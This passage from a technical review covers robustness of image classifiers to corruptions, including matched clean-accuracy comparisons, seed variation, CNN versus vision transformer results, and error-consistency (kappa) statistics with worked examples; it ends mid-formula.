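Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that this magnification can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even when the weights themselves don't magnify anything. In their construction, one input has a lower rank than the other, meaning that fewer independent row patterns are needed to build its matrix. A photograph is close to low rank because a few patterns account for most of it, while independent noise in each pixel adds many new ones.

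One test of the idea used perturbations of equal energy, meaning that the squared pixel changes had the same sum before clipping to the valid range. Some altered each pixel independently, some added the same random pattern to every row or every column, and some only strengthened or weakened patterns already in the image. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 with batch normalization lost much less accuracy under the last kind than under the others, so the size of a perturbation does not by itself determine how much accuracy falls.

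Soleymani and colleagues compared small networks with and without batch normalization to isolate its effect. They tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are grey and 28 pixels wide. The normalized networks often stayed accurate in faint noise but lost accuracy abruptly past a moderate level, while the others generally declined more gradually. It is unclear whether this holds for large photographs. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests on ImageNet, batch normalization lowered VGG-19's average error under corruption.

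The theorem does not fully explain these curves. It concerns specially constructed pairs of inputs, and when Soleymani and colleagues tried random pairs, the magnification hardly grew with depth. The matrix in the theorem also holds a batch of inputs, one per row, whereas the experiments measure the rank of a single image. Adding the same pattern to every row or column barely changes an image's rank, and may even lower some measures of it, yet it was often about as harmful as adding independent noise. Departing from the image's existing patterns seems to matter more than raising its rank.

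In the last stage before the label, a large vision model summarises an image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu and colleagues measured how far the embedding moves under ordinary image editing. They applied each alteration at five strengths, scaled every embedding to length 1, and found the radius of the smallest ball that contained them all. A radius of 0 means the editing does not change the embedding, and 1 is the maximum.

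Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on the altered versions of an image fell roughly linearly as this radius grew. They showed this for two classifiers, one built on CLIP and one on DINOv2, using ImageNet and a collection of food photographs. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half well. Measuring the radius requires no labels, so anyone with a fitted line can estimate the loss of accuracy on new, unlabelled photographs.

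We would expect a straight line if the embeddings' distances from the boundary were spread fairly evenly, because each equal increase in movement would then carry about the same number of images across. In classifier A, where all images are equally far from the boundary, the relation would be curved. Liu and colleagues did not measure these distances, so this explanation is untested.

The radius also doesn't show which direction an embedding moves. An embedding can move a long way without approaching a boundary, or cross one after a short step. On ImageNet, the CLIP model's embeddings spread most under defocus blur, which lowered its classifier's accuracy by 8.3 points, but frosted-glass blur lowered it by 9.4 points with a smaller spread. The radius doesn't explain why one model's embeddings move more than another's, either. Larger CLIP models generally had a larger radius than smaller ones,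 but the larger of two DINOv2 models had the smaller radius.

Liu and colleagues reduced the spread under JPEG compression, while hardly changing clean accuracy, by training CLIP further on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. One term in the training objective moved the embeddings of compressed copies closer to those of the originals, and a second was added to keep the embeddings of clean images where they had been. Training on one kind of noise can lower accuracy on foggy images, so a developer who uses this method should check other corruptions before concluding that the model is more robust in general.

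## Whether equal clean accuracy means an equal fall

Classifiers with the same clean accuracy often lose similar amounts of accuracy when photographs are damaged, but there are enough exceptions that an equal fall can't be assumed without testing. Even networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can lose different amounts.

### Trends across many models

Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that models with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors. Their own results include pairs of networks that fit this remark and pairs that don't:

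| Pair | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 | 22.9 and 22.9 | 68.2 and 66.4 |
| ResNet-50 and Multigrid | 23.9 and 24.6 | 76.7 and 73.3 |
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.6 and 25.8 | 73.4 and 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-11 | 30.2 and 31.0 | 84.7 and 93.5 |

The third pair differs by 0.2 points in clean error but by 8.2 points in mCE, or about 6 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images. Multigrid, which processes the image at several scales in each layer, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but did better on corrupted ones.

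A few pairs can't show how typical such differences are. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. Every model did worse on the new photographs, but among the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

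*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to about 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. On CIFAR-10-C, a straight-line fit to clean accuracy explained 99.0% of the variance in accuracy on foggy images across 790 models, and 94.0% on images with changed brightness across 519. In the fog test, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line.

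Both groups stretched the axes before fitting their lines, because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1. Miller and colleagues used $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal probability function $\Phi$, so that the trend has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})+b$$

A model's distance above or below such a trend is its effective robustness. If $\beta(x)$ is the corrupted accuracy that the trend predicts for a clean accuracy of $x$, then the effective robustness of classifier $f$ is

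$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

If $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.5$, a model with 80% clean accuracy should score 60.2% on corrupted images, and one with 76% should score 55.4%. If they actually score 62% and 60%, their effective robustness is 1.8 and 4.6 points. The second model makes more errors on corrupted images, but it exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. When two models have equal clean accuracy, $\beta$ is the same for both, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their accuracy on corrupted images.

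A method can raise effective robustness without being useful if it lowers clean accuracy a lot and corrupted accuracy somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a given model's accuracy on the harder test. In one test, they scored each model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but relative robustness among the ResNet-50 models averaged −8.5 points, so the same network without this training was usually the better choice.

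### Corruptions that break the trend

The trends are weaker for some synthetic corruptions. When Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over 38 corruptions, several models with special training or extra data scored well above the trend line. Their advantage hardly carried over to ImageNetV2. The correlation between effective robustness under corruption and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

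Clean accuracy poorly predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise, even for ordinary models. Miller and colleagues found that it explained only 44% of the variance in noisy accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they generated noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so that it was strong where photographs vary a lot and weak where they vary little, clean accuracy explained 93%.

They explain this with a simple model in which the images of two classes form clouds of points around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier labels an image $x$ by the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$, and its accuracy is

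$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

If a corruption enlarges the clouds by the same factor in every direction, the fraction shrinks equally for every classifier, so classifiers with equal clean accuracy lose the same amount of accuracy. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma'$ instead changes $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma+\sigma'^2I$, which most harms classifiers that rely on directions in which clean images vary little.

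For example, suppose one classifier uses only a coarse feature, which averages $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Another uses only a fine feature, which averages $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both classify 84.1% of clean images correctly ($\Phi(1)$). A corruption that multiplies both standard deviations by 1.5 lowers both accuracies to 74.8%. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy only to 83.1%, and the second's to 62.4%. Real photographs resemble this example, because most of their energy is in coarse patterns.

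Models of equal clean accuracy can have sizeable gaps in corrupted accuracy even when the line fits closely, because the share of variance explained also depends on how much the models differ overall. If corrupted accuracies across all the models have a standard deviation of 0.5 after the transformation, a line that explains 94% of the variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.12 around it, or 3.4 percentage points for models near 80% accuracy. A line that explains 99% leaves 1.4 points, and one that explains 44% about 10.

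Many corruptions follow the trend more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The worst case they found was a change of hospital rather than a synthetic corruption. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance for this task) to 95%.

### One recipe, fifty networks

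The models above differed in design, data or training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting weights. Clean accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They also took one copy of BiT, a much larger ResNet pre-trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying only the seed and the method of setting the initial values for this stage. Clean accuracy averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

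They then tested every network on ImageNet-C at level 5. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

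Under pixelation, the ResNet-50s varied more than 20 times as much as on clean images. If two researchers each trained one of these networks, the two networks' accuracies under pixelation would differ by more than 3.4 points about a third of the time. The limited size of the test set, 50,000 images, adds at most about 0.2 points to the spread, so it cannot explain this variation. It could explain much of the spread under brightness. The ResNet-50s may have varied little under contrast partly because their accuracy was already so low. BiT, which is far more accurate under contrast, varied more than twice as much as the ResNet-50s did.

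Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would do well under corruption. For every corruption examined, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with clean accuracy included zero, so each correlation was smaller than about 0.28 in either direction with 50 networks, or 0.36 with 30. Performance under one corruption also poorly predicted performance under another. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, the rank correlation with clean accuracy was somewhat higher, at 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

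D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because good performance on clean images does not determine which of many possible networks training will produce. Their result is compatible with the linear trends, which describe models whose clean accuracies differ widely. These networks differed by about a tenth of a point, too little for clean accuracy to predict which would do better on perturbed images. A trend can correctly predict that a model with 86% clean accuracy will do better under pixelation than one with 76%, but it does not help in choosing between two models at 76%.

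### CNNs and vision transformers

According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that vision transformers lose less accuracy than CNNs were often based on comparing large, extensively pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

Recent work still uses different training for different designs. *Suppress and Diversify* uses PyTorch's standard training recipes for its CNNs, the DeiT recipe for its ViT, and the procedures in the original papers for its other transformers. That is reasonable for testing whether a new method improves each network, but it can't show which design is more robust. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CNN and transformer versions of CLIP that OpenAI trained on the same dataset. This removes one difference, but the versions also differ in input resolution, patch size and activation function.

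In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. Both trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data. The training recipes differed in the optimiser, the schedule for changing the training step size, and data augmentation, so the researchers aligned them in stages.

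| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error | Gap to DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 | 4.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | – |

Bai and colleagues label these errors mCE, but they are probably plain average error rates. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had similar clean accuracy, with an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61%. Most of the apparent improvement from 76.7 to 57.9 therefore probably comes from the choice of formula.

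A better training recipe for ResNet-50 removed 5.6 points of its 9.9-point gap with DeiT-S, even though it lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues still conclude that the recipe is not the main cause of the gap, because DeiT-S stays ahead whatever recipe ResNet-50 gets. But in another test, changing the recipe put ResNet-50 ahead. An attack that pastes textured patches onto the picture left ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S with 47.7%. ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 52.4% when it was trained with two of DeiT-S's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of other training images into the picture.

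DeiT-S also kept its advantage under corruption after longer training. After 300 passes, it had a clean accuracy of 79.9% and a corruption error of 42.8%. The closest match in clean accuracy was ResNet-101, with 80.2% and a corruption error of 45.8%, but it has twice as many weights, so the two models were no longer matched on size. Bai and colleagues also trained each design to imitate the other's outputs. ResNet-50 still had a corruption error of 54.2% when imitating DeiT-S, while DeiT-S had an error of 49.3% when imitating a ResNet-50 whose own error was 55.6%.

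These experiments suggest that the design matters, and Bai and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to self-attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* by giving CNNs other features of transformers. All their networks used the 300-pass DeiT training recipe and about the same amount of computation. One CNN, ResNet-DW, almost equalled DeiT-S on clean images (79.7% against 79.8%) but had a corruption error of 50.1%, compared with 42.8%. Cutting the input into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a ViT does, lowered its corruption error to 44.3% but reduced its clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers also helped. A CNN that combined these changes had a corruption error of 42.3% without self-attention.

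Wang and colleagues describe this CNN as more robust than DeiT-S, but half a point is too little to establish that. Both teams trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with the 300-pass DeiT recipe. Bai and colleagues got 78.1% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 50.3%, while Wang and colleagues got a higher clean accuracy, 78.4%, but also a higher corruption error, 51.2%. Because repeating nominally the same experiment changed the corruption error by 0.9 points, more than the gap between the redesigned CNN and DeiT-S, those two networks can fairly be considered tied.

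Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to forcing a common recipe on different designs. The shortened DeiT recipe of Bai and colleagues, they argue, makes the transformer perform well below its best. They compared networks trained with their own standard recipes, using natural changes in the images instead of corruptions. Most of the networks had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Accuracies, in percent, for two groups with similar clean accuracy were:

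| Network | Type | Clean | Art and other renditions | Hard photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 77.9 | 46.4 | 24.1 | 33.5 |
| BiT-R152x2 | CNN | 78.0 | 48.0 | 27.2 | 35.7 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 86.3 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 50.1 |

Among the networks with 78% clean accuracy, the CNNs are at least 15 points ahead of the transformer on sketches, but one of them ties with it on hard photographs. The two more accurate networks differ by less than 1.5 points on every test. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner overall.

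The hard photographs come from ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, so ResNets are at a disadvantage. *In Transformer We Trust?* cites a comparison in which transformers scored 28.1% on it and comparable BiT models 6.5%, and part of that gap probably comes from how the test was built. The review also reports a test that favours CNNs. When researchers slightly altered the phase of an image's wave patterns (how the waves line up), transformers lost accuracy more steeply than ResNets.

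Two models with equal clean accuracy may also stop being equal when the input images are preprocessed differently. When Pinto and colleagues changed the preprocessing for BiT-R50x3, its clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 24.1% to 46.7%, while its accuracy on sketches hardly changed.

### How large a gap has to be

A difference between two trained networks is evidence about their designs only if it is larger than new seeds would usually produce. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated how much this raises the bar in medical imaging. They add the variation between seeds, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, to the usual standard error from the choice of test images:

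$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{images}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

More test images shrink only the first term of the formula. In their simulations with a seed variation of 1 point, a gap had to exceed about 3 points to support a claim that one method beats another, and a gap of 1 point remained doubtful however many images the test used. Even with unlimited images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or 1.4 points, so a method with an observed lead of 1 point would have about a 24% chance of being the worse one.

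Sanchez and colleagues took their 1-point spread from studies with fewer than 200 test images, and they warn that it may be too high for large test sets. It is too high for clean ImageNet photographs, where D'Amour and colleagues found a spread of only 0.1 points, but too low for pixelated ones. The next table applies the formula to the ResNet-50 results at level 5, with all figures in percentage points. The calculation assumes that both designs vary equally between seeds, ignores the small error from the choice of images, and allows a 5% chance of ranking the designs wrongly.

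| Corruption | Spread between seeds | Gap needed, one run each | Gap needed, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Researchers who estimate the spread from their own five runs need slightly larger gaps, because that estimate is uncertain. The 7.3-point gap between ResNet-DW and DeiT-S would pass even the strictest of these tests. It is also an average over all corruptions, so it should vary less between seeds than a gap on pixelation alone. The 3-point gap between ResNet-101 and DeiT-S is probably real too, but its size is uncertain without repeated runs.

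This correction applies to claims about a design or a training method. Someone choosing between two finished networks does not need it, because they will use those networks as they are rather than retrain them with different seeds. They only need enough test images to compare the two.

To compare two designs, researchers should give them the same training images, including any used for pre-training, and the same input size and preprocessing. Choosing the training recipe is harder, because a common recipe may suit one design better. It is safest to report two comparisons, one with a common recipe and one in which each design gets its own best recipe after the same amount of tuning. The gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S was 7.6 points with the DeiT-S recipe and 4.3 with the best recipe found for ResNet-50.

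Next, they should adjust the size or training time of one network until the clean accuracies agree to within a tolerance chosen in advance. If they pick the best match from many candidates, some of the agreement will be luck, so they should confirm it on clean images they didn't use to choose it. Any remaining mismatch matters because corrupted accuracy changes with clean accuracy, by about 1.2 points for each point in the invented trend above.

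Finally, they should train each design with several seeds, test every network on identical corrupted images, and compare the gap between the two designs' averages with the spread between seeds. They should do this separately for each corruption, since the spread under pixelation was eight times the spread under brightness.

### Three ways to match accuracy

Matching on clean images is only one option. Consider two invented networks, C and D, tested with impulse noise. Accuracies are in percent.

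| Share of pixels replaced | 0% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 76 | 68 | 60 | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| Network D | 76 | 64 | 52 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

C and D are equally accurate on clean images, but D's accuracy falls faster as noise increases. At 9% noise, D has lost 36 points and C only 24. Comparing accuracy at each noise level is the right way to choose between two networks with equal test scores for use in bad conditions. However, it gives only weak evidence about whether they fail in different ways, because D makes more errors at every noise level, and the extra errors alone will make its list of failures different.

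The second option is to match accuracy at a given severity. To match C at 9% noise, researchers would need a version of D that also scores 52% there, perhaps a larger one with a clean accuracy of 84%. They can then test whether the two networks misclassify the same photographs at that level. But they can't use this pair to compare how fast accuracy falls there, because they chose the networks to have equal accuracy at that level. They would also need a new pair for each severity, and the networks in a pair may differ in size or training.

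The third option keeps the networks the same and adjusts the severity until both reach the same accuracy. C scores 52% at 9% noise, and D does so at 6%. By straight-line interpolation, C reaches 60% at 6% noise and D at 4%, while C reaches 34% at 17% noise and D at about 11%. C therefore tolerates about 1.5 times as much noise as D throughout this range. An engineer can use that ratio, for instance, to decide how noisy a camera sensor may be. Unlike a gap in percentage points, the ratio doesn't necessarily shrink when both networks approach chance. But the two networks no longer receive the same images, so if C fails on a photograph that D labels correctly, the cause may be the extra noise in C's copy.

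## Measuring whether two classifiers fail on the same images

We can compare how two equally accurate classifiers fail on the same damaged photographs by counting how often both are right or both are wrong, then subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Without the subtraction, the count means little, because it is high for any two accurate classifiers. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time will agree in this sense on 90.5% of images even if their errors are unrelated. At an accuracy of 71.9%, they will still agree on about 60%.

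### Subtracting chance agreement

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that makes this correction. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, to a list of right and wrong answers. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong:

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}}=\frac{N_{\mathrm{both\ right}}+N_{\mathrm{both\ wrong}}}{N}$$

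If the classifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$p_{\mathrm{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\mathrm{obs}}-p_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 750 of 1,000 images, and 150 of their errors fall on the same images:

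| | Second right | Second wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First right | 650 | 100 |
| First wrong | 100 | 150 |

They agree on 800 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$, and kappa is $0.175/0.375=0.467$. If they share more or fewer errors, kappa changes although both accuracies stay at 75%:

| Shared errors | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.333 |
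| 62.5 (expected by chance) | 0.625 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.467 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.733 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1 |

*More Accurate, Less Human* describes kappa as a rescaled covariance. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

When two classifiers have equal accuracy, kappa is the ordinary correlation between their lists of right and wrong answers. Accuracy determines only the average of each list, so kappa can vary even when the accuracies are fixed.

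Both classifiers must receive the same damaged files. If each test adds fresh noise, even a single classifier can have low agreement with itself across two tests. For the two invented classifiers with equal error counts under Gaussian noise at $\sigma=1$, kappa between two such tests would be 0 for A and about 0.41 for B, whereas it would be 1 for both if the files were identical.

Researchers should also calculate kappa separately for each severity level. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on 1,000 slightly blurred photographs and both 30% accurate on 1,000 heavily blurred ones, with unrelated errors at each level. Kappa is 0 at both levels. But if a researcher pools the photographs, both accuracies are 60%, the expected agreement is 0.52 and the observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is 0.375. The pooled kappa is positive only because both classifiers are less accurate on the heavily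 blurred photographs. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) calculates its measures separately for each distortion and severity, because pooling can mix different patterns of agreement.

### How unequal accuracy limits kappa

Kappa still depends on accuracy even though it corrects for chance agreement, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann acknowledge. If one classifier makes more errors than the other, it must misclassify some images that the other gets right. The observed agreement can therefore be at most $1-|p_1-p_2|$.

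If one classifier is 90% accurate and another is 60% accurate, their errors overlap most when the worse one also misclassifies every image that the better one does. Their observed agreement is then 0.70 and their expected agreement is $0.54+0.04=0.58$, so the highest kappa they can reach is $0.12/0.42=0.286$. Someone who saw only this value might conclude that the classifiers work in different ways, when it is low entirely because of the gap in accuracy.

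This limit matters for any comparison across severity levels. For networks C and D, the invented pair tested with impulse noise, the last row shows the highest possible kappa at each noise level:

| Share of pixels replaced | 0% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C, accuracy (%) | 76 | 68 | 60 | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| Network D, accuracy (%) | 76 | 64 | 52 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
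| Highest possible kappa | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Even if D failed on every photograph that C failed on, kappa would fall as noise increased. Researchers who want to know whether two networks' failures diverge as damage increases should either match the networks' accuracies at each level or plot the highest kappa those accuracies allow beside the measured one.

Kappa is uninformative if either classifier is right on every image or wrong on every image. The two classifiers then agree exactly as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 0. For example, a perfect classifier and one with 99% accuracy agree on 99% of images, and the agreement expected by chance is also 99%. If both classifiers are always right, or both are always wrong, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

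### Kappa as a share of copied answers

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If a second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals the share it copies.

In the example with 150 shared errors, the second classifier would copy 46.7% of the first classifier's results, including about 117 of its 250 errors. On the other 133 images that the first classifier got wrong, the second would be wrong a quarter of the time by chance, which adds about 33 shared errors and brings the total to 150. Real classifiers do not copy each other, and the model concerns only whether an answer is right, not which label the classifier gives.

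If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor:

$$\kappa=p_{\mathrm{copy}}\cdot f,\qquad f=\frac{1-p_1^2-(1-p_1)^2}{1-p_1p_2-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the accuracy of the reference classifier, whose results the other classifier copies, and $p_2$ is the copier's final accuracy. The numerator is the probability that exactly one of two independent classifiers, both with accuracy $p_1$, is right about an image. The denominator is the same probability when the second classifier has accuracy $p_2$ instead. When the accuracies are equal, $f$ is 1.

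When two classifiers differ in accuracy, the factor and the share of copied answers both depend on which classifier is the reference. For the pair with accuracies of 90% and 60% and a kappa of 0.286, the factor is 0.43 and the copied share is 67% if the better classifier is the reference. If the worse one is the reference, the factor is 1.14 and the copied share is 25%. A researcher who reports the share therefore needs to name the reference.

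The correction is unnecessary if the reference is right on exactly half of the images, because $f$ is then 1 whatever the other classifier's accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend this reference accuracy for experiments that compare many models with people. To compare several classifiers with one reference network, a researcher can choose the severity at which that network scores about 50%, provided the images still show the labelled objects.

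### Intervals and significance tests

Kappa can change noticeably when a few images move from one cell of the table to another, so it needs a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, resampling images as for an mCE interval. Each draw must keep both classifiers' results for an image together. For every sample, they recalculate both accuracies, the expected agreement and kappa. The interval spans the middle 95% of the kappas.

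The interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.53 for the example with 150 shared errors, and from about 0.68 to 0.78 for the one with 200. So 1,000 images are enough to distinguish these two cases.

The width of the interval depends on accuracy as well as on the number of images. The next table gives approximate widths from the standard large-sample formula, for two equally accurate classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5:

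| Accuracy of both | 160 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

These figures fit the simulations of Klein and colleagues, in which the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials (a trial is one image shown to both classifiers). They recommend using at least 1,000 trials, aiming for an accuracy near 75% and staying below 90%. With few trials and accuracy near 0 or 100%, the bootstrap also tends to give values that are too low. This happens because kappa is 0 in samples where one classifier has no errors or no right answers.

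The advice to aim for 75% accuracy comes partly from experiments on people, who lose motivation if a task is too hard. That concern doesn't apply to networks, so 50% accuracy is slightly better for comparing two classifiers. Running many trials is also easier without human participants. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the interval for two classifiers at 75% accuracy would be only about 0.02 wide.

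The copying model also lets researchers estimate the width before they collect any data. They choose the two accuracies and the kappa they expect, then work out the share to copy, $p_{\mathrm{copy}}=\kappa/f$. The second classifier's accuracy on the remaining images must be

$$\tilde p_2=\frac{p_2-p_{\mathrm{copy}}\,p_1}{1-p_{\mathrm{copy}}}$$

In a simulation of two classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 70% and a kappa of 0.5, the second classifier copies whether the first was right or wrong on 59% of the images and is right on 55% of the rest. Repeating the simulation many times with a given number of images shows how much the measured kappa would vary.

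A significance test asks a different question, which is whether the measured kappa could have arisen from independent errors:

1. For each classifier, draw a plausible accuracy from a beta distribution based on its numbers of right and wrong answers. This step allows for the uncertainty in the measured accuracies.
2. Simulate $N$ right or wrong answers for each classifier at these accuracies, with no connection between the two.
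3. Calculate kappa for the simulated answers.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas at least as far from 0 as the measured one.

For two classifiers at 75% accuracy, 95% of the simulated kappas would lie within about 0.15 of zero with 160 images, and within about 0.06 with 1,000. A kappa of 0.1 could easily be due to chance with 160 images but not with 1,000.

Passing this test is a weak result, because some images will nearly always be hard for both classifiers if they were trained on similar photographs. A researcher usually wants to know whether classifier A agrees more with B than with C. To find out, they can draw bootstrap samples of the images, calculate both kappas from each sample, and check whether the confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

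### Fifty-two models with overlapping intervals

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to a published ranking of 52 models by their error consistency with people on distorted photographs from the model-vs-human dataset. Each condition (one distortion at one strength) had 160 to 640 images. The published score averages kappa over the human observers, then over the strengths of each distortion, and finally over the distortions. Klein and colleagues recalculated this score for each of 10,000 bootstrap samples.

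Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the apparent differences between models were unreliable, although the larger gap between people and models remained. The overall order was more stable than the order of neighbours. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original and bootstrap rankings was 0.88, which means that about 6% of model pairs switched order on average.

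Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is a strict test for a difference here, because all the models labelled the same images. A sample with unusually hard images can lower several scores at once and leave the differences between them almost unchanged. An interval for the difference between two models' scores might therefore exclude zero for some pairs whose own intervals overlap.

Klein and colleagues found a similar problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they match primate brains and behaviour. Among the 30 models with the highest error consistency, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less certain than those for the 52 models because Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers. Klein and colleagues had to simulate the answers with the copying model and assume each model's accuracy.

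### Comparing the wrong labels

Kappa treats two wrong answers as agreement even if one classifier calls a bear a cat and the other calls it a book. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, therefore introduced misclassification agreement, which uses only the images that both classifiers mislabel. Let $\tilde p_o$ be the share of these images on which they give the same wrong label, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the shares on which the first and second classifier answer $k$. Then

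$$\mathrm{MA}=\frac{\tilde p_o-\tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e},\qquad \tilde p_e=\sum_k a_k b_k$$

This is Cohen's kappa again, applied to the labels themselves. It corrects for two classifiers choosing the same wrong label just because both use that label often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend kappa to take account of both the wrong labels and the classifiers' confidence. They designed their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, but they also give a version for classifiers. If $q_1(k\mid x)$ and $q_2(k\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to label $k$ for image $x$, the observed agreement over $N$ images is

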